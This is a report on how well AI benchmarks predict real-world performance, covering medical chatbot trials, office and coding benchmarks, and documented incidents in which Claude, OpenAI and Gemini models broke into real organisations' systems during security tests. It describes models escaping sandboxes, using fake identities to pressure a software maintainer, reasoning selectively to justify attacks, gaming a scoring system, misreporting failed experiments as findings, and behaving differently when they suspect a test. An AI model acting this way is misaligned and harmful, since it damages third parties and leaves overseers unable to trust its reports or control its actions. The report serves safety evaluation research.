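The most direct evidence about real patients comes from Google's medical chatbot AMIE. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues had 100 patients at a Boston clinic describe their problem to AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. For the 98 who kept the appointment, the researchers compared AMIE's suggested diagnoses with the diagnosis supported by their medical records eight weeks later. AMIE's first suggestion was right in 56% of cases. The right diagnosis was among its first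 three suggestions in 75% and among its first seven in 90%.

AMIE leads the conversation. It chooses questions based on what information is still missing, then summarises the patient's answers so that the patient can correct mistakes. The Oxford participants had to decide for themselves what to mention, and Bean and colleagues recommend that medical chatbots take the lead in asking for information. The AMIE trial suggests that a better design can reduce the first loss. It does not address the second, because the patients then saw a clinician who could read the transcript and who made the decisions.

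A physician watched all 100 conversations and never had to stop one. The true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be about 3%, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The supervisors flagged one invented statement and clarified clinical points in five cases, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*.

The clinic had already ruled out emergencies, and the researchers excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints. During the chat, two patients still wanted help with one of these excluded subjects, although they had booked their appointments for something else. The study had no comparison group of patients without AMIE, so it cannot show whether AMIE improved anyone's care.

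*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a later randomised trial, offered to 5,960 American adults in Google's health app. The trial compared a basic chatbot with two versions that guided people through preparing for an appointment. Clinicians rated the guided conversations as more thorough and better suited to the person's health, and users of the guided versions more often felt prepared. Because all three groups used a chatbot, the trial does not show whether a chatbot is better than a search engine. Feeling prepared is also weak evidence of a better decision, because people readily prefer chatbots that flatter them.

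In an earlier study, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people who brought their own health questions rated a chatbot that asked for context as more helpful than an ordinary one, but were neutral about which better helped them achieve their goal.

### Microsoft's simulated cases

In October 2026, *Science* published much more favourable results for MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that starts with a short description of a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On 325 emergency department cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

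This design removes one weakness of exam questions, because the system has to gather the facts itself. Dominic King, who heads Microsoft AI's health unit, made the same criticism of exams in NDTV's *Microsoft AI Beats Doctors In Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases*: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." But the answers to the system's questions came from another AI system with access to the case file. If the file lacked an answer, that second system could invent one consistent with the file, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*. It did not forget symptoms or misunderstand questions as a worried patient might, and no patient had to act on the diagnosis.

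The comparison with physicians is also limited because Microsoft tested generalists working alone, while specialists or teams normally handle cases as hard as those from the journal. When clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases, they corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, so some answers may have been marked correct for matching a wrong diagnosis. Much of the accuracy came from the underlying model. GPT-5 reached 78.9% on the journal cases with only a short prompt, and Microsoft's system added about four points while reducing the estimated cost of tests, as UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* explains.

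The results do not contradict the Oxford trial. Microsoft's study tested whether an AI system can work out a diagnosis when it controls the investigation and gets clear answers, while the Oxford trial tested whether ordinary people make better decisions with a chatbot than without one. Microsoft's result is more relevant to a hospital that wants a second opinion for its doctors. A health service that plans to make a chatbot the public's first point of contact needs a trial like Oxford's.

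Microsoft plans a study in Boston in which consenting patients will use the system alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with doctors' decisions. The study will test how well the system handles descriptions from real patients, but not what those patients would have done with its advice at home, because doctors will still be in charge of treatment.

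## Office and coding work: equal scores, unequal results

An employer can compare a model's work with what its own staff would have produced. Epoch AI did this in November 2026, testing six models on tasks its staff do regularly (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. When Epoch graded their work by hand, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task.

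### Epoch's tasks and grading

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains the method in its account of an October round with slightly older models. The tasks include designing graphics, planning research projects and running a pilot experiment. Models have to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. For each task, Epoch lists what it would expect of an employee's work, and a model's score is the share of those items that it meets. Epoch could hand over a task if a model scored 100% on it, but with any lower score someone has to find and fix the mistakes.

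A model can therefore have a high average without finishing anything. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one with an independent probability of 82%. The chance that it meets all of them is 0.82²⁰, or about 2%. To have an even chance, it would need to meet each requirement about 97% of the time. (Real mistakes tend to cluster, which makes a perfect result somewhat likelier than this.)

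Some of the mistakes were basic. In October, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low in a pilot experiment that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. In November, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, so asking them to review their own work would probably not have helped much. They did better on clearly defined tasks, and two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch would expect of a contractor.

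Two models can tie on an index by being good at different things. Lee gives an example from the previous generation in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part, but scored 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Yet both models averaged 65% on Epoch's own tasks in October, so different strengths do not always lead to different results at work.

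The gap between the newer pair may come from how well each model works out what the user wants, which benchmarks rarely score. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, argues that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles with this. His argument rests partly on users' reactions, which are weak evidence, but it would explain the gap. Most benchmarks tell the model exactly what to do, so a model loses few points for being bad at guessing what someone meant.

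### Limits of one employer's sample

Epoch's October round used 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so the size of a 17-point gap would be very uncertain. If the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference would run from about 4 to 30 points. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval would include zero.

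The finding that no model met the standard on any task also depends on which tasks Epoch kept. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

The two models rank in the opposite order on other sets of tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, though they considered it bad at software engineering. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional assignments. But as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out, the two models ran at different effort settings in that comparison, and Fable 5.2's score left out nine of the 122 tasks.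 Epoch's results are good evidence about which model Epoch should use, but much weaker evidence about which one would suit a law firm.

### How SWE-bench Verified grades a fix

Code seems easier to grade than a chart or a research plan, because a computer can run it. For years, the best-known coding benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem began as a real issue, such as a bug report, that a programmer later fixed. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own fix.

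The grader then runs two sets of tests that are hidden from the model. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second set already passes and checks that the change has not broken anything else the tests cover. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

OpenAI helped build SWE-bench Verified and released it in August 2024. Three software engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed fair. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and models that had already seen the answers.

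### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, mostly tests that rejected working solutions.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. In one problem, a tool had to be changed to read Python's type hints. The tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the issue, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not requested in the issue. One problem came from a code change that fixed three bugs, but the model received a description of only one and failed unless it fixed all three.

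The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, and amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. If none of those could be solved from the issue text, a model that solved every other problem would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark could show little further improvement, and a model might gain the remaining points by knowing what the hidden tests checked for.

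### Models that had seen the answers

Some models had information that the problem descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the issue did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that a later version of the software had introduced this setting.

This is contamination, meaning that a benchmark's questions or answers were in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid here because the benchmark and the projects it draws on are public. To see how widespread it was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash recited much of one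 problem when given only its identification number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them through its questions, but OpenAI checked the strongest cases to make sure it had not given too much away. The results are convincing evidence that all three models had been trained on some of the answers, but they don't measure how many points this added to the models' scores.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken.

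| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro (public set) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks audited closely | 138 | 286 |
| Tasks found to be flawed | 82 (16% of the set) | 200 to 249 (27% to 34% of the set) |
| Best score OpenAI cites | 80.9% | 80.3% |

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, the broken tasks that the leading model passed make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of these have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Others have unstated requirements, which the model may have guessed or remembered. A rising score on such a benchmark probably still reflects better programming, but nobody can tell from the score how much better.

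### Passing code that maintainers would reject

Even a well-made test checks only what the code does when it runs. The maintainers of a software project, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures how much difference these extra criteria make. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). The maintainers reviewed 296 fixes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and decided which they would accept.

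The maintainers did not know who or what had written a fix. METR also gave them 47 fixes by human programmers that the same projects had accepted in the past, and they approved only 68% of these. Reviewers evidently disagree with each other, or apply different standards at different times. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

adjusted score = share of issues with an acceptable fix / 0.68

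To allow for inconsistent reviewing, a model whose fixes the maintainers would accept for 34% of issues gets an adjusted score of 50%. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores from the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points. Even with it, the maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

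Some of the rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others passed every test but broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the problem. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 issues, Claude 4 Opus on 60 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 63, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

METR's result seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit because the two studies counted different things. OpenAI checked whether a problem's tests could reject a correct solution, and found faulty tests in most of the problems it audited. In METR's study, the maintainers also reviewed particular fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one issue. Even when a hard problem's tests are faulty, a model that fails them has often written bad code anyway. OpenAI also chose problems that a strong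 model kept failing. SWE-bench Verified can be too strict on those and too lenient on many of the others, and the two errors do not cancel out for any particular model.

The study has limits. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer normally revises a change after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the style problems, and it does not claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they would normally have. Newer models may do better.

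The gap may help explain METR's surprising finding in early 2025 that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. At the time, the best models could pass the tests on 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues. When a fix passes its tests but isn't good enough to accept, the developer still has to read it, work out what is wrong and repair it.

### How test settings change a score

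A score depends on how the tester runs the model as well as on how a question is worded. Epoch AI found that the same model's scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, ranged from 74% to 80% under different settings.

The effect is larger for agents, because a model can act only through other software, which shows it files, runs its commands and controls when it stops. Epoch found that changing this software could move a model's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for one model and 15 for another. Many companies announce new models that improve on the previous one by less than that.

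On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its agent software, its computing environments and the limits on how much text a model could use. Scores improved significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, and its chart now shows only results from the new version by default. If someone compared old scores with new ones, part of any gain would come from the upgraded test setup.

Running models in different software can even reverse their ranking. ShellBench, a benchmark from November 2026, gives agents personal tasks in a simulated world of emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts. GPT-6 Astra did better than Fable 5.2 in an agent program called Pi, but worse in Anthropic's Claude Code. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that one of Meta's models succeeded on 56% of attempts in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. That difference of about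 18 points is as large as the gap between the two leading models on Epoch's tasks. In most cases the choice of model still mattered more than the choice of software, but the software mattered more for stronger models. A company should therefore test a model in the program its staff will use.

### Quieter failures in long projects

Most coding benchmarks give a model one problem at a time, but office work often depends on an instruction in last week's email or a correction in a chat. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduces a benchmark that includes scattered information of this kind. Specialists from companies including Google and McKinsey built four multi-week projects containing 91 tasks, such as making a financial model or a board presentation. The files include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, and some contradict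 each other. Artificial Analysis keeps the tasks private to make it less likely that models have trained on them.

Graders check each piece of work against a list of requirements and compare its analysis and presentation with those of another model's work. At the launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best overall score, but it met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half of the requirements.

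The weaker models often missed relevant files, submitted something unusable or submitted nothing. The stronger ones more often produced a plausible document that left out some of the requirements, including ones scattered across the files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes this as failing "more quietly". These are shares of each group's failures, so the stronger models don't necessarily make more of these mistakes in total, but the mistakes they still make are harder to notice. A manager can see immediately that a spreadsheet won't open, but has to know about an emailed correction to notice that the spreadsheet ignores it.

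Even the stronger models did worse when a requirement depended on more files, meeting about 55% of requirements that appeared in the instructions alone and about 40% of those that needed five or more other files. Checking finished work seemed to help with presentation. Fable 5 looked at images of its output about 21 times per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about once every ten tasks and often submitted documents without ever viewing them.

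A good-looking result can also hide a weak one. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an example from the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance jobs, in which GPT-5.5 had to design a building in 3D. It submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model itself was badly shaped and had no surface detail.

### What indexes still track, and the cost of hand grading

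Benchmark scores and performance on real work tend to improve together. Scores on AA-Briefcase rise with Artificial Analysis's general intelligence index, although Google's models did worse than their place on that index suggests. On the Remote Labor Index, the share of freelance jobs that the best agent completed to a professional standard rose from 2.5% to 16% in eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. At OpenAI, agents' estimated success on research tasks that take a person two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores on work benchmarks to rise as models become more useful, but warn that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that a model can do a whole job.

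An average success rate can also hide large differences between tasks within a single workplace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

Two rival models released within weeks of each other may have nearly the same index score. A company choosing between them would learn more by grading their work on its own tasks, though this takes much more effort than running a benchmark. Grading is also subjective. Epoch's staff acknowledged this when they first tried it, and METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human fixes that their own projects had once accepted.

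An AI judge would be cheaper. The Center for AI Safety built one that opened each piece of freelance work in the proper software and assessed whether a client would accept it. It ranked the models correctly but overstated their success, in one case by nearly three times. A company could use it to choose between two models, but would still need a person to decide whether the work was good enough to send to a client.

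## Claude models that broke into real systems during security tests

An agent with internet access can do harm before anyone has looked at its work. On 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents, across seven test runs, in which Claude models broke into the computer systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment Anthropic was using. The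 instructions did not limit where a model could look for the flag. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

### What the four models did

| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside organisation's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information | Used up its text allowance, after eight attempts to give up |
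| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and took user data | Recognised that the company was real, but did not stop for that reason |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Ran out of time while preparing a second attempt |
| Internal research model | Broke into a company's systems after its assigned target shut down | Stopped when it recognised a real company |

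The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. In each one, a single model worked alone on its task, and Anthropic found no sign that any model pursued another goal or tried to hide its actions. The Opus 4.6 version accidentally made its own target unreachable, then tried to end the exercise, but the command to end it did not work.

### How Anthropic found the incidents

Anthropic started looking for such incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found the first three incidents within a day. The two affected organisations that it managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed anything.

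This first review relied on an AI agent to search the records, and it missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across those runs in August while gathering records for METR, and found the Opus 4.6 incident from January. It then searched about 481 million records, including training runs and tests unrelated to security. A first scan picked out 9.2 million records (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

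### From operational failure to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software testers use to run a model.) According to this account, the models mistook real systems for parts of the exercise because they relied on what Anthropic had told them about the internet. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models, the internal one, had stopped by itself.

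By 31 August, Anthropic still blamed operational security but had added two faults in the models to its explanation (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The September assessment calls these faults biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action) and recklessness (continuing a task even when this could cause harm).

The July account relied heavily on the models' written reasoning. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the malicious software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

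### Rerunning the record with altered evidence

Anthropic tested the models' explanations by resampling. Researchers take the record of a run up to a chosen point, change something in it and let the model continue from there. They do this many times, and another model classifies the results. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought everything was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have made it attack less often.

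The researchers added realistic details to what Mythos 5 had just read when it was about to commit to its plan. This raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, the same as before. That is hard to reconcile with the July explanation, because the model's behaviour stayed the same even though its stated view of the situation changed a great deal.

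Evidence that the target was real did affect the model's behavior, however. When the researchers added a line stating that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It seems to have needed near certainty that the target was real before it would stop, but someone about to release malicious software ought to stop when much less certain than that.

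In a second experiment, Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 was biased in how it interpreted evidence. It showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident by itself and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the results pointed to a real system. During the incident, only 1% of Mythos 5's actions were followed by a clear judgment of that kind.

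Part of that gap may be reasonable, because the copies had not read Anthropic's false statement that there was no internet. A calculation with invented numbers shows how far the statement could excuse the model. Suppose that it justified putting the chance of a real connection at only 1%, and that each new result was three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After n independent results, the odds that the connection is real are

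(0.01 / 0.99) × 3ⁿ

After five results the probability is about 71%, and after ten it is above 99%. Real evidence is less independent than this, since a very good replica would produce all of these results. Still, the probability should have risen over nearly 1,900 actions. Instead, Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. When researchers paused the record shortly after it had committed to its plan and asked about this possibility, it acknowledged it in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the software, the figure was close to zero.

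In one exchange, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead despite that risk, it lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found hints of doubts that the model had not written down, but considers that evidence weak.

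The model's own recent turns also weakened the effect of a reminder about the permitted scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the decision. It never stopped without a reminder. A developer therefore cannot assume that a rule given at the start of a long task will have the same effect hours later.

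Resampling is limited because the reruns start from a record that already contains questionable behaviour, which the model may simply continue. In longer reruns, another model also has to make up the outside world's responses. Anthropic trusts comparisons between altered and unaltered records more than any single rate.

### Permission and a way to stop

The same method pointed to a different problem in Opus 4.7. When asked follow-up questions, the model identified its target as a real company 89% of the time, yet it also answered 75% of the time that it was authorised to be there. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, and the model kept interacting with the company's system in about two thirds of reruns. A notice on the system prohibiting access reduced this to 23% of reruns, mostly viewing without changing anything, and a direct instruction from the operator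 reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 had not considered who had given it permission, and when researchers asked, it answered every time that nobody had.

The internal research model had been the encouraging case in July because it stopped. When Anthropic reran the record from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might still have stopped later. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be

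1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 43%

But if the same reasoning led the model to pass up one opportunity after another, it could have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which possibility is closer to the truth. Either way, one good outcome was weak evidence that newer models behave better.

The effect was much larger when the researchers told the internal model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every rerun from the point where its target shut down, the model then gave up within four turns. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up without that encouragement. Some of the harm might not have happened if the exercises had offered a working way to quit.

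### The British incident and an independent check

A separate incident occurred in late July, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was testing Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the July review, Anthropic had found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs. The difference suggests that the frequency of a failure can depend heavily on test conditions, although the two rates cover different models, exercises and degrees of misconduct.

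In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

Anthropic resampled this record too. Adding a warning about harm to real people to Mythos 5's notes before the attack cut the share of reruns in which it attacked from 83% to 13%, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of reruns, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the people were real. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models began the attack in 0% to 13% of reruns.

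Anthropic was judging its own product in all of these experiments, so AISI's separate investigation is important. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people were simulated. The problem was particularly pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other companies produced similar results.

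### Replicating the behaviour in a simulation

Seven runs are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built a simulated version of the situation. The model gets a capture-the-flag task on an imitation of the internet, and the only solution lies outside the permitted scope. Another language model runs the simulation as an automated auditor. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outside system or deceiving someone, 82% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so 31% and 33% of the time, respectively.

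Anthropic advises caution about these rates. The auditor tries to bring out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, and nobody knows how often such conditions arise in ordinary use. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had also correctly described the situation as fake in some way. If a clumsily written message reveals the simulation, a model that continues may have reasonably concluded that the situation isn't real.

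That objection weakens the comparison with real use but does not invalidate it, because Mythos 5 and the internal model had wrongly reached the same conclusion on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the scene as simulated.

Opus 4.7 took a severely harmful action in 22% of the simulated runs, less often than the two newer models, yet it had attacked a real company in four separate runs. So a rate of about 30%, though much lower than Mythos 5's, does not mean that a model would leave real systems alone.

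Some Claude models also tried to get past limits in tasks that didn't ask them to hack. Anthropic gave models ordinary coding and data tasks that they could not complete without testing or breaking the boundary of their isolated environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, tried in 70%.

### Why testing before release gave no warning

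Anthropic tests every model for misconduct before release, but it had never run a security exercise in which the task had no permitted solution and there were mixed signs about whether the environment was real. A model that can find the flag where it is supposed to be has little reason to look elsewhere. Testers also learn little from an obviously artificial environment about how the model would treat a real company.

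The incidents also differed from Anthropic's tests in length. Anthropic is now extending those tests to cover runs of thousands of turns, tasks that are impossible as written, and groups of agents working together. During training, it had not been measuring biased reasoning closely.

One set of test results did hint at the problem. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not finish a task, and one without them. The version without them did slightly worse on tests of conduct, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found this version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the exercises a mistake. OpenAI had made a similar choice with GPT-4o, when it gave more weight to users' favourable reactions than to a vague sign of trouble.

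Anthropic could not identify a single cause of the biased reasoning, but it suspects that reward hacking contributed to the incidents. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that the website or application was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer tasks, some of which were impossible to solve because of design faults. Much of a model's training takes place in simulations, so it may lean towards assuming that a situation is simulated when it is unsure. But the episodes became rarer as training went on, which counts against the idea that training consistently rewarded them.

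### A known kind of failure at a new severity

Anthropic maintains that the four incidents were not a new kind of misalignment. It had already reported that Claude Fable 5 justified price-fixing in a business simulation after calling it unethical, and that Claude Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials without permission. The company accepts that the incidents were more severe than anything it had reported before, and that its tests had not predicted misconduct this serious.

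These statements are compatible. Anthropic could know that a model sometimes argues its way around a rule without being able to predict that it would do so for a day and a half while attacking a stranger's computer. The failure still counts as unexpected, even though Anthropic had recorded milder examples. The British incident is harder to call familiar. AISI described the behaviour in its test as "possible, sustained, and new", and according to Infobae, Anthropic had never seen such severe dishonesty in its own evaluations.

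Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that an exercise has a solution and to state which systems are in scope. It also wants limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has left a connection open, the claim is false and the model has to work out what to do, but the instruction still applies.

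### Other companies' incidents and METR's investigation

The OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's search was different. In July, OpenAI models exploited an unknown software flaw to get out of an isolated test environment, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Kumari also mentions an incident with Meta's Muse Spark. Google confirmed that Gemini had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

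Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's independent report on the case, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and that some 1,200 had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). According to the METR report, the agents found a general way to cheat on their benchmark within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept it. No Claude model coordinated with others in this way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes its models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks, a more direct admission than Anthropic's first account.

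METR also agreed to investigate all four Claude incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to the records and to staff. Its 5 November report on Anthropic, which is separate from that investigation, deals with how AI speeds up the company's research, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* explains. Most of what outsiders know about the four incidents therefore still comes from Anthropic.

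### Newer models in a test with deliberate openings

In November 2026, Anthropic published a broader test called Siren. The researchers gave six Claude models routine maintenance tasks in isolated environments with deliberate weaknesses, and left useful files or credentials outside those environments. Mythos 5 misused this material in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and the newest models (Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series) in 0.6% to 1.6%, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026).

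Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the newest models still looked outside the test environment, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Adding a description of the environment and six explicit rules made the models leave it 68% to 96% less often, but Mythos 5 still left it in nearly a quarter of cases.

The four newest models showed much less misuse than the two older ones, but Anthropic's researchers do not know whether they were more careful because of their training or because they suspected a test. In 43% to 67% of scenarios, the newer models mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, compared with 29% and 36% for the older ones.

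## Models that recognise when they are being tested

The doubt about the Siren results applies to any score for behaviour. If a model acts differently when it thinks it is being tested, the score measures behaviour that users never see. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" both for a model's ability to tell tests from real use and for its statements that it is in a test.

### When recognition distorts a score

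Suppose a model misbehaves at rate m when it takes a situation for real and at rate t when it suspects a test. Let q be the share of test scenarios in which it suspects a test, and r the share of real uses in which it does. Then

rate in the test = q t + (1 − q) m

rate in use = r t + (1 − r) m

and the test understates misbehaviour by the difference, which simplifies to

(q − r)(m − t)

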